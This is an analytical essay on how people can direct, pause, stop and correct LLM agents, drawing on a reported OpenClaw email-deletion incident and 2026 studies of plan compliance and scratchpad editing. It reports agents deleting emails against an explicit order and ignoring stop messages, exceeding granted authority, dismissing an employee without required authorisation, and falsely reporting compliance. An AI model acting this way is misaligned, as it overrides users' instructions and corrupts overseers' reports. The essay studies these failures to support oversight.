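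A user can easily tell an LLM agent to ask before deleting anything, and its deletions will usually be visible as tool calls. But the same model chooses the action and decides whether the rule applies to it. The basic LLM loop has no separate check like TRAC's, so the scaffold carries out whatever call the model writes.

Some orders to ask permission also have no distinct action to trigger them in an LLM agent. A TRAC agent abandons a survey by selecting a plan that has the feature Abandon, but an LLM agent can abandon one by working on something else and never returning to it. The LLM agent may never make an explicit choice to abandon the survey, so nothing would prompt it to ask permission.

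A permission rule can disappear while an agent is working, as happened in one widely reported incident. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, gave the open-source agent OpenClaw access to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the scaffold shortens the history to fit the model's context. According to Yue, the agent lost her instruction during compaction. It then began deleting emails. Willison (2026) reproduced her account and screenshot on his blog.

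The account rests on Yue's own posts, and compaction is her explanation. It is unclear how many emails the agent deleted. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only an attempt to delete emails, whereas the AI-written summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says hundreds were deleted. But the screenshot shows the agent issuing bulk-delete commands while she told it to stop.

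TRAC keeps its permission rules separate from the history, so the interpreter would have found the rule on the next turn however long the agent had been running. An LLM scaffold can similarly keep important rules in a part of the prompt that it never shortens. That would have prevented this kind of loss, though the model would still have had to follow the rule.

Agents also overstep in cases where no one has reported that an instruction was lost. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found in October 2026 that agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of test runs. The rate in everyday use could be quite different, since it depends on how often a task gives an agent a reason to overstep.

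### Why "stop" didn't stop it

Yue sent three messages in three minutes: "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent carried on, and she had to run to the computer hosting it. The model may have disobeyed her, or it may not have processed the messages in time.

An agent's scaffold has to decide when a new message reaches the model. OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, part of its current documentation, describes the usual sequence:

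1. The model asks for one or more tool calls.
2. The supervisor sends a message while a call is running.
3. The call finishes. If other calls were due to follow it one at a time, the scaffold skips them. If the scaffold launched several together, they all finish.
4. The scaffold adds the message to the context, after the results of the calls.
5. The model reads the message and chooses what to do next.

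OpenClaw also has modes in which ordinary messages wait until the agent's whole run has ended. If Yue's agent was in such a mode, the model couldn't have obeyed her in time. The software has changed since February, so the current documentation isn't enough to determine what happened in her case.

It does show that asking an agent in ordinary language to stop doesn't confirm that the work has stopped. The software handles a recognised stop command separately, cancelling the run without waiting for the model to act on it. OpenClaw's notes for test release 2026.2.24 list "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" among the phrases that now count as stop commands. The list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* includes all three messages that Yue typed. The note on the change doesn't mention her, but the timing and wording make a connection likely.

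A phrase on the list works only if it is the entire message. "Stop deleting the newsletters" is still an ordinary instruction, which the model has to read and interpret. Replit's documentation for its own agent, *Message Queue*, describes a similar separation, with one control that sends a waiting message into the current work and another that stops the work. The lack of a plan therefore doesn't affect stopping, but only when the supervisor uses the control that acts on the software.

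Even then, some work may continue outside the loop. OpenClaw's agents can start background commands, and interrupting an agent while it waits for one doesn't stop the command, so a supervisor who has stopped the agent still needs to know what else it has started.

### Methods, parameters and steps

An instruction such as "Try the aid organisations before you send a truck" is likely to work if the agent is about to make that choice. It resembles the revisions in InterruptBench, and the supervisor doesn't need to know what the agent would otherwise have done. The instruction is weaker as a standing preference, because the agent has to retain it and recognise each new case where it applies. The supervisor also can't choose among the methods the agent is considering, whereas a BDI interpreter can choose among its applicable plans. If the supervisor asks for the options, the agent will write some,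 but it may leave out the one it was about to use.

A parameter is easy to name in an instruction, but its value may be stored in many places. Suppose the supervisor moves the staging base from the stadium to the airfield. The new message mentions the airfield, but the stadium still appears in the earlier history, in a half-finished form and in orders the agent has already sent to three trucks. A BDI agent would also have to correct those orders, but any later step that uses its variable for the base would get the new value. An LLM agent has to work out which mentions of the stadium are out of date. The supervisor can at least check the agent's tool calls to see which value it used.

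Ordinary language has its greatest advantage over a plan library in adding steps. "Check the bridge as well" gives the agent a new task even if nobody has written a plan for it. The request is clear, although the agent may forget it later.

Removing a step is different because the supervisor has to know or guess that the agent intends to take it. A supervisor who suspects that the truck will visit the school can tell the agent to skip it, but one who has never heard of the school can't, and has no list of stops to find it in. The supervisor can also restrict the order of future actions, as in "check the bridge before the road", but "swap the last two stops" has no meaning if the agent hasn't recorded any stops. Even if the agent's activations represent stops, the supervisor can't access them there.

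### Putting work on hold

Pausing the whole agent is simple. The scaffold waits for the current tool call to finish, saves the context and stops calling the model. The model needs only the saved text, so the agent can continue days later.

The world may have changed in the meantime, and the LLM agent has to decide to check the road again without any stored conditions to prompt it. But it may be better at handling what it finds. It could often get past the expired web session that stopped Thangarajah and colleagues' assistant by recognizing the login page and logging in again.

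The harder request is "Leave the survey, help with the evacuation, then carry on where you stopped". Both tasks share one history, and no separate record marks the survey as suspended. If the evacuation takes hundreds of actions, compaction may remove the details of where the survey stopped, or even the instruction to return to it. A supervisor can reduce the risk by pausing this agent and giving the evacuation to another.

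### Calling off the conference paper

Cancelling a task combines most of these problems. In this version of the conference paper example, Alice's assistant is an LLM agent. It has taken a paper number from the company's registry, asked her manager for clearance and set up a daily reminder about the draft. It has also reserved a hotel room, because a colleague mentioned rooms were running out. Alice then writes, "I can't go to the conference, so cancel the submission."

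Without stored clean-up methods, the agent has to work out from its history what it has started, which of those things still matter, and how to end them.

| What the assistant has done | With stored clean-up methods | With an LLM agent |
|---|---|---|
| Taken a paper number | The submission plan's abort method cancels it | The agent has to find the number and infer that it should cancel it |
| Asked for clearance | The clearance plan's abort method tells the manager | The agent has to notice that the manager may still be working on the request |
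| Set up a reminder | The tracking plan's abort method removes it, if a programmer wrote one | The agent has to remember that the reminder will continue without it |
| Reserved a hotel room | Nothing happens, because no programmer foresaw the booking | The agent can cancel the room, perhaps after checking the fee |

With the full history in context, a strong model might well do better than the stored methods. It can find the hotel booking. If the registry is offline, it can try again later or tell Alice, whereas Harland and colleagues' agent would abandon the clean-up method. It can also distinguish between dropping the clearance request because Alice has been promoted and dropping the whole paper, so she doesn't need to know which structure to abort.

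But Alice can't tell from the agent's answer whether it found everything. If compaction has removed the registry's reply, the context may no longer show that a number exists, and "I've cancelled everything" could be an accurate summary of what remains there. Stored abort methods may be incomplete too, but a programmer can inspect them before anything goes wrong.

The LLM agent may also undo too much. Alice said nothing about the draft, which she might want to send to another conference, or about the clearance request, which her co-author might still need. A stored method would make the same mistake every time, so somebody could find and correct it. An agent that works out the clean-up anew each time could keep one draft and later delete a similar one.

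Alice has another problem if she doesn't trust the agent to stop when asked. The stop command ends the run, so that run can no longer cancel the hotel or write to the manager. If she sends an ordinary message instead, the agent can clean up, but it can also carry on with the submission. A BDI interpreter avoids this choice because it blocks the normal steps while it runs the abort methods. Alice can partly reproduce this by stopping the agent and starting a new run with the instruction to undo what the old one began. But she would be relying on the same model to repair the work, which is a poor option if she stopped it for deleting the wrong emails.

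None of the experiments described here measures how well LLM agents do this. InterruptBench's retractions remove a condition from a request, such as an unnecessary search filter, and don't require the agent to release anything it has reserved or promised. A useful test would cancel tasks at different points, shorten the history in some runs, and count the commitments the agent failed to release and anything it undid that it should have left alone.

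### Asking what comes next

If the supervisor asks where truck 4 is going after the clinic, an LLM agent without a plan has no record to check. It will probably still answer, but the model generates that answer after it receives the question.

The answer then becomes part of the context and can influence the next action. Suppose the agent replies that the truck will go to the depot for fuel, and the truck does go there. The agent might have chosen the depot anyway, or the question may have led the model to choose it and then follow its own answer. The difference may not matter to a supervisor who only wants a chance to object, but it matters to someone who wants to know what the agent would have done if nobody had asked.

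Questions about past actions are even less useful, because the answer can't influence what the agent has already done. SmarterArticles recounts that when Yue asked OpenClaw whether it remembered her instruction not to act without approval, it replied that it did and that it had violated the instruction. This reply seems to contradict her explanation that the instruction was lost, but the model could have given the same answer even if it no longer had the rule when it started deleting, because she had restated the rule in her question and the deletions were in the conversation.

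## Do LLM agents follow a written plan?

A supervisor who can't look up an agent's next step can give the agent a written plan before it starts, or ask it to write one. Many coding agents already have a short plan in their system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads at the start of a task. The supervisor can then refer to the plan's steps, but the model can still depart from them. Experiments from 2026 show that written plans influence agents, but that editing a plan doesn't always change an agent's behavior in the way the edit would suggest.

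### Scoring a run against its plan

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a scaffold for fixing reported bugs in software projects. They used four models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. Most of the runs were on 497 bugs from a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified. SWE-agent's standard plan has four phases:

1. **Navigation:** find and read the relevant code.
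2. **Reproduction:** write a test that fails because of the bug.
3. **Patching:** edit the code to fix the bug.
4. **Validation:** rerun that test, and write new ones, to check the fix.

A program assigned each action to the phase it attempted, or marked it as outside the plan. The researchers then calculated three scores for each run. In the formulas, Φ is the set of phases in the plan, *m* is the number of phases, and *T* is the set of phases and other kinds of activity that occur in the run.

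coverage = |Φ ∩ *T*| / |Φ|

order = LIS(*i*₁, …, *i*ₘ) / *m*

fidelity = |Φ| / |Φ ∪ *T*|

Coverage is the share of planned phases that the agent attempted at all. Fidelity falls when the agent does things outside the plan, so one extra kind of activity on top of the four phases gives 4/5. For the order score, *i*₁ to *i*ₘ are the step numbers at which the agent first entered each phase, listed in the order of the plan. LIS is the length of the longest increasing subsequence, which is the most numbers one can keep from that list, without rearranging them, so that each is larger than the one before. The overall score is the geometric mean of the three:

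compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

In one of the researchers' examples, the agent spent four steps trying to reproduce the bug before it looked at the code. It first navigated at step 5, reproduced at step 1, patched at step 8 and validated at step 10. Dropping the 5 from that list leaves 1, 8 and 10, so the order score is 3/4. The agent attempted every phase and did nothing else, so coverage and fidelity are both 1:

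compliance = (1 × 3/4 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.91

The table compares this run with two others from the same paper.

| What the agent did | First step in each phase | Coverage | Order | Fidelity | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the plan in order | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tried to reproduce the bug before reading the code | 5, 1, 8, 10 | 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Read the code, patched it and submitted | 1, none, 4, none | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.63 |

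This agent got a nearly perfect score of 0.91 even though it began with the wrong phase and didn't fix the bug. A supervisor who cared about the order would call that a failure. Skipping a phase lowers the score more, because it reduces both coverage and order, so an agent that leaves out one phase and does the rest correctly scores 0.83.

A high score also doesn't show that the plan had any effect, since the agent might always work in this order.

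With the standard plan, Devstral-small nearly always went through all four phases in order but also did things outside the plan, such as running the project's existing tests. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan (its average fidelity was 0.99) but often skipped phases or took them in the wrong order. DeepSeek-R1 complied least. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction for easy bugs and kept closer to the plan for hard ones.

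With Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, successful runs had higher compliance scores than unsuccessful ones. With DeepSeek-V3, the difference could easily be due to chance, and with GPT-5 mini, unsuccessful runs scored slightly higher, perhaps also by chance. These comparisons don't fully support Liu and colleagues' claim that following the plan helped all four models. The results when they removed the plan are better evidence that it is useful.

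### Changing the plan

The researchers ran the agents with the standard plan and seven variations.

| Change to the plan | What the agents did | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the whole plan | GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small kept much of the workflow; the DeepSeek models mostly read code and then patched it | Fewer with every model, especially DeepSeek-R1 |
| Remove reproduction | GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small still did it in some runs | Fewer with every model |
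| Remove validation | Some runs still included it | Far fewer with GPT-5 mini, slightly fewer with DeepSeek-V3 |
| Add the project's existing tests at the start and end | GPT-5 mini ran them first, as planned; Devstral-small read the code first; DeepSeek-V3 skipped many phases | Slightly fewer with GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, clearly fewer with DeepSeek-V3 |
| Add a summary of the changes at the end | Little else changed | About the same, except with DeepSeek-R1 |
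| Put patching before reproduction | Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first; DeepSeek-V3 often went straight to patching | Somewhat fewer with GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, about the same with DeepSeek-V3 |
| Repeat the standard plan every five steps | DeepSeek-V3 complied more; the others complied about as much as before | More with every model |

DeepSeek-R1's results are hard to interpret. It repeatedly wrote its tool calls in the wrong format on 349 bugs when the plan left out the reproduction step, and on 413 when the plan added a final summary. Neither change concerns tool calling, so a small edit to a plan can break unrelated behavior, at least in a model from 2025.

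Removing the reproduction phase from the plan harmed GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small more than removing the entire plan. Both models reproduced bugs less consistently with the shortened plan than with no plan, so they seem to have taken the omission as a reason to skip the step. But the omission didn't work reliably as an instruction, since they still reproduced the bug in some runs. Similarly, if a supervisor deletes the school from truck 4's written plan, the truck may go there less often but not skip it every time. An explicit "don't visit the school" might work better, but Liu and colleagues describe removing phases, not forbidding them.

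Putting patching before reproduction comes close to testing whether a plan directs an agent or only matches its habits. Devstral-small is the best model to check because it nearly always did both patching and reproduction. In the runs where it fixed the bug, its coverage was 0.99 and its order score was 0.75. An agent that kept to the old order would go through the new plan's phases in an order such as 1, 3, 2, 4, which gives a score of exactly 0.75. Devstral-small therefore seems to have ignored the swap almost every time, yet its overall compliance score was still 0.84.

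The results from the other three models are less informative because those models often skipped reproduction, and a run without it is consistent with either order. *AgentLTL* (2026), which checked agents' tool calls against formal rules, also found problems with order. The overall sequence of calls was the weakest part of compliance for every model it tested.

### Workflows learned in training

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models fall back on workflows they learned in training. The main evidence comes from the runs without a plan. In most of them, Devstral-small went through the navigate, reproduce, patch and validate phases in that order, with some other activity in between, though nobody had told it to. The DeepSeek models had a shorter default workflow and often submitted a patch without testing it.

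These defaults predict fairly well which changes to the plan would hurt each model's results. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small already ran existing tests without being told to, and adding those tests to the plan made little difference to their results. DeepSeek-V3 did not run them by default and did worse when the plan included them, though the tests' long output may also have distracted it. It already tended to patch early, and moving patching forward in the plan did not hurt its results. It fixed 196 bugs with that plan and 191 with the standard one, but the difference disappeared when the researchers looked only at bugs with consistent results.

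Differences in how well models follow instructions could explain why Devstral-small complied with the standard plan more than DeepSeek-V3 did. They don't explain why Devstral-small, the most compliant model with that plan, kept the old order when the plan changed. Still, the argument rests on four models, and the researchers inferred the habits from the agents' behaviour, not from the training data.

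Coding agents in real projects also seem to follow some instructions reliably and ignore others. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) used programs to check 2,053 written project instructions against the code that agents later produced. The average compliance rate was 59.8% but the median was 100%, because agents tended to follow an instruction either always or never. Some of the apparent violations may be checking errors, since nearly three in ten of the programs that the researchers examined by hand were wrong, often because they were too strict.

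Supervisors often write a plan because the agent's usual approach isn't what they want. If an agent follows a conventional plan, that is weak evidence that it would follow an unusual one. An easy precaution is to run the agent without a plan first to see what it does by default, and then watch it most closely where the plan differs from that.

### Harder tasks and newer models

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of bugs whose fixes the models are less likely to have seen in training. Compliance fell by 13% on average. The DeepSeek models spent most of their effort reading and editing code and often never reached validation.

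The fall could come from the difficulty of the bugs or from their unfamiliarity, and the comparison can't separate the two. It also covers only 31 of the original 266 bugs, the ones that at least one of the four models could fix with the standard plan. The models fixed almost none of the bugs in the full set.

Some newer coding models skip phases much less often. In *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) used a program to detect when agents patched before finding the bug, finished without a patch, or submitted without validating. On SWE-bench Pro, it found at least one of these problems in 80.7% of DeepSeek-V3's runs, 43.9% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 1.9% of MiniMax-M2.5's. MiniMax-M2.5 is also far better at fixing the benchmark's bugs. But its makers optimised it for coding, so it may have already learned the workflow that the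 plan describes. The study did not test this by swapping two phases of the plan.

A better test would use instructions that a model can't have learned in training. In *HANDBOOK.md*, Panavas, Minus and colleagues (2026) gave agents office work in fictional companies, each with a handbook of 20 to 124 pages. They changed the rules for every task, including who could approve what and when to stop, so an agent that relied on a typical company policy would make mistakes.

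In July 2026, the best of 30 configurations, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting, met every requirement in 36.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 23.5%. The standard is strict: a run had to pass about 13 checks on average, and allowing a single mistake roughly doubled the leading scores in an earlier round. The scores also reflect more than plan following, because the handbooks contain many standing rules as well as procedures. But they show that capable models still miss written requirements that don't match a familiar routine.

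### Does a plan lose its influence as the agent works?

An agent might start by following a plan, then drift from it as error messages, file contents and its own reasoning accumulate. Liu and colleagues therefore tried repeating the plan every five steps. All four models succeeded more often with the reminders, but only DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan more closely, so the reminders may have helped partly by refocusing agents on the bug rather than by enforcing the sequence.

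Mehta and Datta used the replays described earlier, a method they call replay pairing, to look for fading inside the network. In Llama-3.1-70B, the difference between the activations with and without the plan shrank by about three quarters after one action. In the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, it fell similarly, from 0.382 to 0.068. The larger model's pattern was much the same for all six kinds of household task. Before the plan appeared, the two versions gave practically identical activations, so the replay worked properly.

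It is less clear what the difference in activations measures. Mehta and Datta point out that one history is longer, the same words appear at different positions, and only one history contains an extra question and answer. Any of these could change the activations regardless of what the plan said. They suggest controls such as replacing the plan with irrelevant text of the same length or shuffling its steps, but they haven't run them.

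The later fall in the difference is also ambiguous, because the agent's later thoughts may repeat the plan and its actions may reveal it. If an agent has picked up a potato and walked to the microwave, the next step is fairly obvious with or without the plan. The difference would then shrink because the agent had been following the plan.

The difference in Qwen3-32B grew to about 0.13, but this result comes from only 15 tasks with longer runs, so it doesn't show that reasoning models retain plans better. Reasoning models are also harder to test this way because they may restate the plan many times in their reasoning. When the researchers tested another model and removed earlier reasoning from only one of the two histories, the activations differed even before there was a plan.

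Mehta and Datta also asked whether the difference shrinks before an agent departs from the plan. In 74.2% of the 31 runs that an LLM judge had marked as straying, the difference fell below 0.05 before the first departure the judge saw. But this set contains no runs that stayed on plan, and the difference usually shrinks quickly anyway, so a supervisor couldn't use the drop as a warning.

Their compression test is more directly useful. Success fell sharply when the scaffold kept only the latest messages, whether or not it also kept the plan. A third version added reminders when a probe predicted that the plan's influence was fading. It gave an average of 6.1 reminders per run and produced only four more successes in 150 runs than keeping the latest messages alone. The researchers warn that the shortened histories differed in length and that they no longer have the results for individual tasks,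 so they can't say how much of the variation is chance. Shortening the history also removed observations and actions, so the drop in success doesn't measure how much the plan mattered.

In a separate test with 30 household tasks, putting the plan back into the context made a difference of at most one task. This seems to conflict with the finding that reminders helped the coding agents. One possible reason is that "navigate, reproduce, patch, validate" remains good advice throughout a repair, whereas a list of household actions goes out of date as the agent completes them or finds that an object isn't where it expected. A supervisor who reminds an agent of a detailed plan should probably also say which steps the agent has finished.

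### A good plan badly carried out

An agent may try to follow a plan and still fail to complete it. To distinguish this from not following the plan, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, gave agents plans for 104 tasks on live websites. An LLM wrote the plans from steps that human experts had marked as essential, and the researchers corrected the wording.

Even with these plans, gpt-5-nano completed every step in only 38.5% of cases and succeeded at 36.4% of the tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded at 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 17.3%. These are small models from 2025. An LLM judged the results, and it agreed with a human check on 43 of 50 tasks. But flaws in the human plans can't explain most of the failures. About a third of gpt-5-nano's actions had no effect on the page, and about a third of the addresses it tried to visit directly didn't work.

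In one task, an agent had to find deals for an amusement park called Great Escape. Its plan was to open the deals section, select the park and read off the deals. It tried three times to choose the park from a menu and failed each time. Many changes to the plan would not have solved that problem, because the agent already intended to do the right thing.

The two research teams would score this differently. Aghzal and colleagues count a step only if it has its intended effect, so by their measure the agent failed to complete the plan. Liu and colleagues' compliance score counts what the agent attempts, so a similar failure in a coding task wouldn't lower it. For a supervisor, Liu and colleagues' kind of measure is better for judging whether the agent accepts direction, and Aghzal and colleagues' kind is better for judging whether direction will get the job done.

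The human plans averaged about three steps, while the plans gpt-5-nano wrote in ordinary English averaged 5.5, and 29.4% of those steps matched nothing in the human plan. Some assumed details of a website that the agent hadn't seen yet. When the agent wrote its plan in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, the average fell to 4.4 steps and the unmatched share to 15.4%. Agents also did better with the PDDL plans than with the English ones, and nearly as well as with the human plans. A supervisor who wants a plan to edit may therefore get a better one by asking the agent for a few short, structured steps.

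The researchers let the agent write one new plan after a failed attempt. Success rose substantially, although the new plans matched the human ones less closely. For English plans, the share of human steps with an exact match fell from 60.6% to 56.1%. Some of the gain may come from a second attempt, but the agent had also learned how the website worked. A supervisor who insisted on the original plan would have kept the agent from using that knowledge.

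### When is leaving the plan good judgement?

Poor compliance may not be a fault, because a plan is a guess made before the work begins, and a competent agent should abandon a bad one. Liu and colleagues write that strict compliance is "neither necessary nor always beneficial". In some runs with the standard plan, an agent wrote a faulty test for the bug and then kept changing its patch to satisfy that test. Without a plan, the same model skipped the test and fixed the bug.

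Agents can also follow a plan too closely. In a case from Liu and colleagues' monitoring study, GPT-5.2-Codex gave an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash a new plan that included editing a file that didn't exist. The agent spent its first ten steps looking for the file and ended without a patch, although it had fixed the same bug before. Agents may be easiest to direct on details such as which file to edit, where training has given them no habit, but a supervisor's mistakes on those details can also do the most damage.

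I think the reply is right about plans that are only a means to a result, but it can't justify every departure that ends well.

A supervisor may want an agent to carry out a step even when it can reach the right answer without it. Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, put business procedures in the prompt and checked which of the prescribed tools the agents used. In a task about vetting business customers, between 31% and 49% of each model's correct answers came from runs that had bypassed the procedure. For Kimi K2.5, the strongest of the four models, the figure was 48%. A company that has to show it carried out the checks couldn't use those answers.

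*Willful Disobedience* (2026) gives a more harmless example, in which an agent does simple arithmetic itself although its instructions require a calculator. The paper recommends separating mandatory rules from optional guidance, since an agent can't reliably guess which is which. Whether an agent succeeds doesn't show whether it followed its plan, so *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) scores adherence separately from the quality of the plan: "A plan may be poor but followed faithfully".

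If a model's departures from the plan depend on the circumstances, that is one sign of judgement. GPT-5 mini skipped reproduction mostly on easy bugs, where the bug report often gave enough information to find the fault, and that looks like a sensible way to save effort. Devstral-small reproduced the bug first almost regardless of the plan. That may well be the better order, but a model with a fixed habit would do the same even when the supervisor had a good reason to want a different order.

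How an agent responds to a reason to stop also matters. In one of Panavas and colleagues' tasks, a vice president ordered an employee's immediate dismissal, but the handbook required written authorisation from one of two other people. GPT-5.5 searched for the authorisation, found none, and dismissed the employee anyway, though it had discovered nothing wrong with the rule. In another task, Gemini 3.5 Flash sent an insurer a request based on an expired laboratory result without opening the result, then reported that it had followed the procedure strictly. An agent that leaves a plan for a good reason can tell its supervisor, who can then overrule it, but a false report of compliance prevents this.

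The clearest test would be to tell Devstral-small that it must patch the bug before reproducing it, and to explain that the purpose is to see how good its first patch is without a test. An agent with good judgement would then have a reason to comply, or could object before starting. If Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first and said nothing, the supervisor would have failed to direct it, even if the patch worked.

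## Does the written reasoning determine what the agent does?

An agent that departs from its written plan may still write out its reasoning before each action, and a supervisor who reads that reasoning in time could try to correct it. The correction works only if the action depends on the written reasoning. As with a written plan, reading the text can't show whether it does, so researchers change this text, called the scratchpad, and watch what the agent does next. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, replacing the whole scratchpad or adding a new conclusion often redirected the agent, but correcting a single fact usually didn't.

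### Ways to change a scratchpad

Suppose truck 4's agent has just written, "The bridge is open. It's the shortest way to the clinic. I'll take the bridge." It hasn't acted yet. An experimenter could do any of the following:

- **Delete** the reasoning and make the agent act without it. If the action stays the same, the agent may not have needed the text.
- **Replace it with filler**, such as a row of dots. This checks whether extra length is enough to produce the benefit.
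- **Edit it in place**, changing "open" to "closed" and leaving the other two sentences alone.
- **Edit and regenerate**, changing "open" to "closed", deleting everything after it, and letting the model write the rest again.
- **Swap it** for reasoning the model wrote in a different situation, such as one where the bridge was closed.

A supervisor needs a correction to change the action in the intended way. If adding "The bridge is closed" to the agent's reasoning makes the truck drive home, the text affected the action but the correction failed. The experimenter also needs to compare the result with an edit that shouldn't affect the action, since any edit might slightly disrupt the model's behavior.

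### A corrected fact and an uncorrected conclusion

In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) built a small file system in which an agent had to archive every unlocked log file without touching a locked one. At the start, the agent saw which files were locked. After its second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job switched one of the locks and announced which file it had changed, but not whether that file was now locked. The agent could always work this out from the history, but only by combining several events.

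Both models broke the rule much less often when they reasoned before each command. With reasoning, Qwen3-8B broke it in 1.4% to 2.3% of its attempts to move or delete a log file, compared with 22.8% without. Qwen3.5-9B broke it in 3.4% to 4.8% of attempts with reasoning and 15.2% without.

To find out what in the reasoning helped, the researchers saved 400 moments from earlier runs of each model and varied the text just before the command. The table shows how many attempts broke the rule.

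| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 43 | 21 of 52 |
| As many dots as the reasoning had tokens | 27 of 58 | 21 of 53 |
| Reasoning the model wrote in another episode | 23 of 28 | 10 of 25 |
| An accurate table of every file's lock and location | 32 of 101 | 20 of 128 |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 | 2 of 46 |

The dots didn't help, so extra length can't explain the benefit. More surprisingly, the accurate table didn't reduce the total number of violations, even though it contained everything the agent needed to know. A smaller share of the agent's attempts broke the rule, but it made many more attempts. It often moved files that the table listed as locked. The model's own reasoning must therefore do more than record the state of the locks. It probably also connects that state to what the agent may do next.

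The researchers then made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked at the start, let the model reason about each, and swapped the reasoning within each pair. With the reasoning written for the locked version, neither model ever moved the locked file. With the reasoning written for the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104. The models moved the file about as often when it really was unlocked (45 and 41 pairs), so they followed the reasoning they were given over the history.

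Editing only the sentences about the lock shifted the model's answer when the researchers asked whether the file was locked, but it changed the move in only one pair. Mouseli and Moayedi infer that the action follows the conclusions and plan in the reasoning. In the truck's case, the edited scratchpad would read, "The bridge is closed. It's the shortest way to the clinic. I'll take the bridge." The truck would probably still take the bridge, because the plan in the last sentence is unchanged.

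In another set of pairs, the file's lock had switched once since the start. Swapping the reasoning still redirected Qwen3-8B, which moved the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs instead of 4. The swap made little difference to Qwen3.5-9B, whose own reasoning rarely led it to move the file in these cases, so there was little behaviour to transfer.

### The same correction in a BDI agent

Suppose a BDI agent is tidying the same files, and its plan for moving a file has the precondition that the file is unlocked. If the supervisor changes the agent's belief from "unlocked" to "locked" before the interpreter picks a plan, the moving plan no longer applies. The supervisor doesn't also have to find and change any conclusion based on the old belief, because the interpreter hasn't drawn one yet.

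The correction can also come too late in a BDI agent. Once the agent has adopted the plan, the new belief stops it only if a programmer also required the file to stay unlocked while the plan runs, or made the agent check again before the move. The agent can therefore keep an intention after dropping the belief behind it. But somebody can read a BDI agent's plan and see whether a change of belief will stop it. In the scratchpad, the model has already drawn its inference, and nothing records which later sentences depended on which earlier ones.

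The timing of an edit also matters, because the standard prompt formats for both Qwen models remove earlier reasoning at each new turn. A correction to the previous turn's reasoning would disappear before the model could read it. Even when the scaffold keeps the old reasoning, an agent that reasons afresh may not depend on it much. Over eight turns, Qwen3-8B's violation rate was only half a percentage point lower with the old reasoning kept, a difference that could be due to chance. Over sixteen turns, keeping the old reasoning lowered the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%, so it may matter more in long tasks.

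Old notes can also do harm. In 75 cases, Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and then a new event locked it. Without fresh reasoning, the agent moved the locked file 31 times if it could see its old notes and 10 times if it couldn't. With both the notes and fresh reasoning, it still moved the file 21 times, apparently because it confused the new event with an earlier one about the same file. In a rerun, labelling each event with its position in the sequence cut such errors from 26 to 13. The labels made little difference for Qwen3.5-9B, but a supervisor who sends several similar corrections could easily number them.

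### Adding a new conclusion

If the conclusion matters more than the facts, a supervisor might do better to write a new conclusion. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this with GPT-OSS-20B in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. Their agent had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a 9 × 9 grid. They stopped the model partway through its reasoning, forced it to choose a direction, and recorded the probability it gave each one.

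In one experiment, researchers combined the prompt from one decision with reasoning from another in which the agent had moved in a different direction. Across 396 such cases, the model gave an average probability of about 0.60 to 0.67 to the direction that matched the borrowed reasoning and 0.13 to 0.17 to the one that matched the prompt. This held whether the researchers used the first tenth of the reasoning, the first half or nearly all of it. But the model had to answer immediately, without reasoning further. An agent that continued reasoning after the first tenth might have checked the grid again and noticed that the borrowed text didn't fit it.

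A second experiment left the model's reasoning unchanged and added one sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct. The table shows how often the model switched to that choice in the 201 cases where the choice differed from what the agent eventually did.

| Probability of the agent's eventual action before the added sentence | Switched to the suggested action |
|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
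| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or above | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases, so most of the switches were due to the content of the added sentence. The added sentence had less effect as the model became more confident, but it still usually changed the choice at 95% confidence. Some of this decline is due to where the sentence was added, since models tend to be more confident late in their reasoning. After the researchers accounted for position, the correlation between confidence and switching weakened from −0.42 to −0.18. They didn't measure whether swapped reasoning also loses its effect as the model settles on an action.

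It is encouraging for a supervisor that one plain sentence at the end of the scratchpad can change what the agent does when correcting a fact couldn't. The sentence also had a much larger effect than the researchers' edits to the model's activations. But the supervisor has to know which action to recommend, which is easy when there are only four directions and harder when a coding agent could run any command.

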